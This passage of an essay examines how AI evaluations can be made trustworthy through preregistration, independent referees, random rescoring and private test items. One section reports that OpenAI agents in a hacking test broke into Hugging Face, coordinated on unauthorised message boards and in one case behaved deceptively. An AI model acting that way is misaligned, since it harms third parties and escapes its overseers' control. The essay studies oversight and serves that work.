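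6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws conclusions, explains every departure from the plan and files the final report next to the original registration.

The pilot comes after registration here, so any changes it prompts will appear as departures from the plan. For a process score, running a pilot first makes more sense, because a new rubric nearly always needs repair. The team can then register the repaired rubric and test it on tasks that were not in the pilot.

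In one of the protocol's six worked examples, a team choosing between two face-recognition systems wants to find out whether the new technique performs significantly better than the existing one, significantly worse, or about the same. The team then turns this purpose into technical objectives by naming five measures, including sensitivity (the share of true matches that a system finds) and specificity (the share of false matches that it rejects). It also names the groups to compare, by race, gender and age, and the conditions to vary, such as lighting and movement.

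Naming all of these in advance stops a vendor from reporting only the measure and lighting that give the best result. But a long list can leave as much freedom to choose among results as no list. If a team tested five measures for three kinds of group in two kinds of lighting, it would make 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The plan also needs a rule for mixed results, such as when a system finds more true matches but accepts more false ones.

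The face-recognition case is hypothetical, and the other five examples apply the protocol to existing studies. They show how to fill in the protocol, but they can't show whether registration would have changed anyone's results. For evidence on that, we have to turn to medicine.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered their outcomes before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

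Registration could have caused such a fall by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the registered one. If the researchers had been free to choose afterward, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their registered outcome are among the 12.

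Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Tougher comparisons can't explain much, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Industry influence should have pushed the results the other way, since 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or free drugs. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

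The outcomes the trials measured also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like weight, blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Such measures are often easier to improve than survival, but this change doesn't explain most of the fall. Among the trials that measured events such as strokes, heart attacks and deaths, 7 of the 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

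Registration coincides exactly with the change of period, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate its effect from that of everything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. The 8% is also a rough figure, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 25%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration probably reduces false successes, but we shouldn't expect it to cut the success rate from 57% to 8% elsewhere.

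### What happens when nobody checks

A registered outcome protects readers only if somebody compares it with the published one. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report the outcomes they planned and to declare any changes. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons to change a trial.

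Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. Only 13.7% of all new outcomes were declared as required.

Not all of these discrepancies are serious. A trial needed only one to count among the 58, and many concerned secondary outcomes. But 13 trials left out at least one planned main outcome. *COMPare* doesn't show whether the changes favoured significant results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

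The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours. The study was possible only because the trials' plans were on record. Registration made the switching visible but didn't prevent it. For AI evaluations, this suggests that a recorded plan will do little good unless someone is assigned to compare it with the report.

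### How far AI evaluators have adopted it

Several guidelines now recommend registration. An unregistered study fails one of the principles in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), even if its design is otherwise sound. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute already uses registration in its evaluations. According to PRML's developer, NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmark evaluations compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

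The developer also cites *Evaluation Cards*, whose record for each benchmark has a field for preregistration. The field was filled for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks, although the studies above show that some AI evaluators do preregister. Reuel and colleagues extract most of the benchmark information automatically from papers and online repositories, and the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of its fields filled. They also leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. The zero therefore shows that registrations are hard to find where benchmark information usually appears, but it is little evidence of how many exist.

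Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government-backed scheme for testing AI applications, asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's developer read all 29 case studies from 2025 and 2026 and could work out the rule for passing in only 3, and only one gave an explicit number. The developer hopes to sell a remedy for this problem but has published the verdict on each case study, so anyone can check the count. When a company doesn't publish its threshold even after testing, readers can't tell whether it set one beforehand.

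### Registering for the next model

Registration works in medicine partly because the patients have not yet been treated, so nobody can have seen the data. Studies of language models lack this protection, because a researcher can try dozens of prompts in private, choose the one that gives the desired result, register it and then run it again as the test.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it, and run the confirmatory test on the first suitable model released afterward. The plan has to define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new release qualifies. It could specify eligible model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score, and what happens if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

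To test the idea, they acted as a dishonest researcher on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one, a model had to say which of a set of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. None were, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, it read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, so the second day should have come out lower about half the time.

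Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. A configuration that succeeded on one model failed on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because chance explains some of the apparent protection. The sample had 100 pairs, and a judge that picked a day at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. The next random judge would then fall short 69% of the time, even if there were no manipulation. Screening out lucky results is still useful, because they are as false as manipulated ones, but a fresh set of diaries would have exposed them too. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small shifts, and they also report results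 for other thresholds.

They registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first suitable model to appear afterward was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok. This supports the proposal, but all seven results come from one new model, so they are closer to one observation than to seven.

The method suits general claims about process scores. For example, a team could register the claim that a rubric's scores predict which patches maintainers will later reverse, and test it with the next suitable judge. The method doesn't suit the bookkeeping example, which compares two particular versions of one agent. For that comparison, the team can get similar protection by using tasks that neither version has attempted, especially if someone outside the team holds the tasks until the team has filed its plan.

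### Surprises, new versions and bad measures

Agents often do things that nobody planned for. Suppose the old bookkeeping agent passes 200 of 400 runs and the new one passes 226 of 400. The new agent's pass rate is 6.5 points higher, but the interval runs from about −0.4 to 13.4, so under the registered rule the team has found no improvement. Then someone notices that in 12 of the failed runs, the new agent emailed a colleague to confirm a figure, which the rubric doesn't cover. If the team counts those runs as passes, the improvement is 9.5 points and the interval excludes zero.

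The team may be right that asking a colleague is a good check. But it searched only the new agent's failures, which biases the comparison in the way described earlier. It should report the registered result as the finding, give the other figure beside it, and count asking a colleague as a check in the rubric for the next test. Registration lets the team learn from the surprise without changing the criteria for a test already under way.

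Some work is too exploratory to preregister. Jessica Hullman's *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a compromise for machine learning. Researchers register the problem, data and measures before training, and the final method after training but before they use the test data. Evaluators could do the same with agents by registering the question before the pilot and the scoring rules after it.

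Hullman and her colleagues watched six doctoral students use this template, then asked what they would have done if the test results had been disappointing. Although the students had just heard why registration matters, three described steps that could have made their results misleading unless they reported those steps in full, such as adjusting the model and trying the test data again. Hullman concludes that registration is "still an honor system".

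Another objection is that models change too fast for a plan to stay relevant. Companies do alter closed models without renaming them, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) warns, and judges are affected too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* found that new versions of Qwen and Mistral judges scored lower than the old ones, while a new Gemma judge scored higher. A team that registers a judge by name alone may end up using a different judge from the one it planned. It can guard against this by using a model whose parameters it can download and keep, or by having the old and new judges score the same runs.

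Lack of time is a weaker reason not to register a plan. *Gubernaut* (2026), which describes a system that regulates simulated emotions in AI agents, locked its plan on 10 June 2026 and looked at the results the next day. It registered the addition of another model separately and left the earlier results unchanged, so readers can see that the study didn't keep adding models until the test succeeded.

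Registration can't fix a bad measure, and this is its most serious limit. A team could have registered TRACE, followed its plan perfectly and reported the results honestly, but in Yan and colleagues' study that trajectory score didn't help predict whether the work was useful. The team can also register a test of the measure itself, with a minimum gain in prediction and a sealed endpoint such as an accountant's later corrections. If the score doesn't help predict those corrections, the team should stop using it to make claims about quality, however carefully it fixed the pass mark.

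### When the same people can change the criteria

Criteria fixed in advance can also be changed later. PRML's developer set a public test under which the project would stop seeking more money if it had not been adopted by 1 December 2026. The developer later moved the date to 1 February 2027 and added new ways to pass. The page records and explains both changes, so readers can judge whether the new test is easier.

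The stakes are much higher for AI companies' policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

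The original pledge mattered most when stopping would be costly and competitors were close. A company that writes its own criteria can decide at that point that they were too strict. There is a case for the new rule, since a pause by one company may do little for safety if its rivals carry on. Dated copies of the policy let outsiders see the change, but don't let them hold the company to the earlier version.

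## What makes a referee independent, and does it help?

Even if a company leaves its criteria unchanged, someone without a stake in the result has to decide whether it has met them. This referee may rescore runs, repeat a whole test or investigate an incident. A company can influence a referee in several ways, so a referee described as "independent" may be free from only one of them.

Suppose the maker of a bookkeeping agent wants an outside firm to confirm that the agent checks its figures. If the maker picks the firm, it can pick a lenient one. Five honest firms might score the same runs differently because some read the rubric more strictly. If their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the most lenient of the five will score the agent about 4.7 points higher than the average firm would. If the maker also pays, the firm knows that next year's contract may depend on this year's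 report. A maker that controls access can hand over the agent's answers but withhold the tool responses that would expose a skipped check. If it chooses the questions, it can ask whether the agent checked its figures but not whether it opened files without permission. The maker may also decide what the firm can publish.

The table shows how these five powers are typically divided for the kinds of referee now in use or under discussion.

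| Referee | Who picks it | Who pays | Who controls access | Who chooses the questions | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who scores blind | The team | The team | The team | The team | The team |
| Benchmark owner who runs the test | The owner | Varies | The developer, until the model is on sale | The owner | The owner |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | Usually the developer | The institute | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
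| Outside investigator | Usually the developer | Grants or the developer | The developer | Both, by negotiation | The investigator, often after redactions |
| Embedded evaluator | Unsettled | Unsettled | The developer, by invitation | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Auditor required by law | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Partly the law | The law and the auditor | Depends on the law |

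When a blinded colleague does the scoring, the team keeps all five powers. The arrangement is still worth having because the colleague doesn't know which version is new, and knowledge of this kind biased assessors in some medical trials.

A referee also needs the means to run the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to the models. When government institutes jointly tested AI agents in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the records don't show Kenya running any models. Kenya therefore helped design the test, but nothing on record suggests that it could have checked the answers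 alone.

Adan and colleagues found the same division in twelve African evaluation projects, where those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partly independent. That result follows partly from their definition, which requires an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat tests. Their treatment of funding is more useful. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a company as only partly the evaluator's, because the company can withdraw them.

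### Auditors the plants could not choose

The strongest evidence that these arrangements change results comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to commission pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the plants came under the new system and the rest kept the old one.

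Plants under the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent technical agency then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile if pollution readings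 followed a bell curve. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives while the limits stayed the same.

Duflo and colleagues could attribute the difference to the reform because the plants under the new system were chosen at random. They can't say which part of the reform caused it, since those plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. The bonus began a year later, but comparing the two years would mix its effect with everything else that changed. A government that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller effect.

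Scoring AI agents differs from auditing plants in two important ways. First, an auditor can measure the concentration of smoke from a chimney, so a second visit can show that a report was false. When two scorers disagree about whether an agent checked its work "enough", the disagreement doesn't show that either score is false, so repeat checks will deter false scores best where the rubric's questions are factual. Second, the plants faced a regulator that could act on the reports. An AI developer that receives a bad report often faces only embarrassment, so truthful scoring may not improve agents as reliably as it made plants cleaner.

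### Two scores for one model

Having a benchmark's owner run the test is one of the more independent arrangements available, because the owner controls the questions and the publication of the results. ARC Prize, a foundation, owns ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

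The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

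OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. With both settings changed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument was reasonable, because ChatGPT and its coding product use these settings, and a test without them measures the model under conditions few customers will encounter.

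ARC Prize kept both harnesses, explaining that the Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its maker built for it. From now on, ARC Prize will report labeled results from both. It also published the scores and costs for all six levels of reasoning effort. The scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapter, so readers can see that each headline figure is the best of six.

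OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Under equal conditions, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn whatever a person can), because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the open-ended real world.

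ARC Prize, the independent referee, provided a second score that OpenAI had no reason to advertise, and an explanation of the difference that anyone could check the announcement against. There is no single correct score, because the choice of harness changed the result by 37 points and both choices are defensible. The independent account mattered more because OpenAI altered five figures in its announcement after publication, according to Fortune reporting that TNW cites. One was Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Some of the edits favoured a competitor.

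Benchmark owners also have a stake in the results. A foundation whose influence rests on one test gains from a widely discussed result and would lose if companies stopped taking part. Publishing the whole table protects readers from bias that could come from the foundation's interests or OpenAI's.

### Six days at OpenAI

An incident investigation gives the company far more control, because the company holds the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

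The researchers spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which no outsider could otherwise have seen. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven questions. In a separate post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the security breach extended. The agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May was also out of scope.

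The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. They couldn't question the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out that the researchers mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. In one case an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively, and a second AI reader suggested that the first had been too harsh.

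OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. As a protection, the researchers had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They also state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

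Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. That goes too far if it means the findings are unreliable. The report disclosed that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which an investigator under OpenAI's control would be unlikely to publish. But the restrictions do limit what readers can infer from what the report leaves out. For example, it doesn't criticize OpenAI's safeguards, but it couldn't have, because they were not among the seven questions.

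### Pledges and laws

One weakness of the OpenAI investigation was that it depended on the company to choose the dates. An embedded evaluator would avoid this by working inside the company all year. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his own company to them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

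These promises come from the companies that the evaluators would examine, and each company can withdraw its own. The same is true of the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary. Daily contact is also a risk, because an evaluator who eats lunch with the developers for a year may come to see their problems as they do. Rotating evaluators would help, as would giving them the right to publish without the company's consent.

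A law can require a company to give outside evaluators access. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

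Under both arrangements, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The audits there were compulsory but still mostly worthless as evidence about particles in the air. A duty to be audited therefore shouldn't reassure anyone until the law also specifies who picks the auditor.

### Who should choose and pay?

Supporters of licensed verifiers point out that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules go out of date quickly. If the state sets the outcomes it wants and lets private verifiers compete to check them, the verifiers can keep their methods current. But this competition can also lower standards, because a developer that can change verifiers will value a quick, cheap and friendly one. The licensing authority has to notice when that happens.

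The AI Frontiers essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that is lenient with a careless developer loses its own money when something goes wrong. LawAI, a legal research institute that also republished the essay, adds an analogy with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but the owner has little reason to pay for their protection. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house, so it has more reason than any single owner to invest in fire safety. Insurers of AI companies might pay for safety research for the same reason.

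But insurers can be strict only about risks they can see. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers don't know which models their customers run, for what purposes, or whether the controls those customers promised exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. Some insurers would rather reduce their exposure. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

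Insurers also lack a full incentive to guard against losses above a policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, a disaster that causes $50 billion in damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. Insurance should therefore work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as wrong payments by a bookkeeping agent. Insurers would also soon have enough claims for such losses to learn whether a process score predicts anything, whereas they lack that data for rare catastrophes.

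*Frontier AI Auditing* keeps private auditors but tries to make them harder to influence. It recommends disclosure of all financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also proposes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It is less definite about payment, recommending urgent work on alternatives to fees from the audited company. Its contributors include staff of organisations that test or insure AI systems, so some stand to gain work from the proposal.

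The paper's most useful idea is a four-level scale that shows readers how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, they see more non-public material and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

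None of these proposals goes as far as the system that worked in Gujarat. An equivalent for AI would charge every developer a levy, pay auditors from the pool, assign them at random and have somebody else repeat part of their work. Connecticut could try this with its five verifiers. A proper experiment would be harder, because Duflo and colleagues needed hundreds of plants and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Researchers could randomise evaluations instead of companies. Some releases would get a referee chosen by the developer and others a referee chosen at random, and a hidden second referee would rescore both groups.

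### Can outside referees do the job?

A referee whom nobody can influence may still lack the access or skill to find a fault. A company can provide some of that access by answering questions instead of sharing documents. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI a list of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence in the results. But the answers came from OpenAI, so they help only if the company was honest. For cases where auditors lack skill, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they subcontract or form consortia, and that companies get a formal chance to correct factual errors. That right needs a clear limit, because a company can easily present an unwelcome judgement as a factual error.

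A referee may also lack independence because it sells to the companies it ranks. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, point to organisations that build a private benchmark, score models on it and also sell access or advice. Such an organisation may come to favour its customers without intending to. Its reputation may be worth more to it than any one contract, but that discourages bias only if somebody would find out. The auditors in Gujarat also had reputations, and they told the truth far more often once another agency was repeating their measurements. Disclosing clients helps readers discount a ranking, but repeat checks also give the evaluator a reason to get the ranking right.

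The broadest criticism of evaluation is that it does harm by giving false comfort. Critics argue that the public takes a tester's silence as reassurance, and that testing makes outsiders prove danger when developers should have to prove safety. Bad results also change little unless a law forces the company to act on them. Gujarat's old audits support part of this argument, since they gave the regulator many clean reports on plants that broke the limit. Defenders answer that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists, so tests have to be developed before the law is written. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics. Meanwhile, referees can reduce the false comfort by publishing their findings with a list of what they were not allowed to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that findings should lapse when the system changes.

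### Rescoring a random sample

A small team can't pay an outside firm to score every run, but it rarely needs to. It can score all its runs itself and have a referee rescore a random sample, as the repeat visits did in Gujarat.

Suppose a developer scores 2,000 runs and passes 62% of them. It hands the locked scores to a referee, who draws 200 runs at random and scores them without seeing the developer's verdicts. The referee fails 14 runs that the developer had passed and passes 4 that the developer had failed. The corrected pass rate is

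0.62 + (4 − 14)/200 = 0.57

or 57%, with a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. If the referee had scored the same 200 runs and ignored the developer's scores, the interval would be about 6.5 points either way. The developer's scores are biased, but they still carry information about the other 1,800 runs. At half an hour per trajectory, the referee needs 100 hours instead of 1,000.

A smaller sample is enough to deter a developer from making up scores. If 5% of the scores are indefensible, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. The developer must not know in advance which runs the referee will draw, or it could score those more carefully. The referee also has to draw from a complete list of the runs, including those that timed out or that the developer excluded, since a sample of the published runs can't show what is missing. To check a comparison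 between two versions of an agent, the referee should sample runs from both.

All of this depends on good records. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) makes it a principle that others should be able to reproduce every result from an auditable trail of evidence. For a process score, that trail must include the full trajectory, the exact rubric and the judge's prompt. The referee also has to make some judgements of its own. If it reruns the developer's judge model with the developer's prompt, it will reproduce the developer's mistakes, and the two sets of scores will agree closely even where both are wrong.

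### Public design, private items

The other inexpensive measure concerns whether the test is public or private. Anyone can check the scoring of a public test, but developers can train on it, deliberately or not. Truong and colleagues cite an early sign of this in GPT-4, which solved all ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones. A private test avoids that problem, but readers have to trust its owner, as with the company benchmark that ranked its owner's competitors.

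They propose keeping the test's questions and answer keys private while making its design public, including what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance test, works this way. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST likewise tests face-recognition systems on images that no vendor has seen and publishes detailed results. These examples show that the arrangement is workable, but they aren't experiments and don't measure how much bias it prevents.

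For a process score, the split would make the dimensions, weights and validation studies public and keep the tasks and their detailed rubrics private. Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing models than when testing students, because a company that serves its model over the internet receives every question as the test runs and could store it. The test's owner therefore needs to replace questions regularly, and can publish the old ones so that outsiders can check its scoring.

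Truong and colleagues also propose keeping scoring thresholds secret. That makes a test harder to game but lets the owner move the pass mark after seeing the results. The owner could prevent this by publishing a hash of the threshold beforehand, as with a pre-registered plan. The owner can also announce two possible sets of scoring weights and choose between them at random, as an evaluator does in one economic model that Truong and colleagues discuss. A developer who knows that verification may count for 20% or 60% of the score can't safely neglect it. The owner should make the draw in public, after the developers have submitted their agents, so that it can't choose weights that favour a particular agent.
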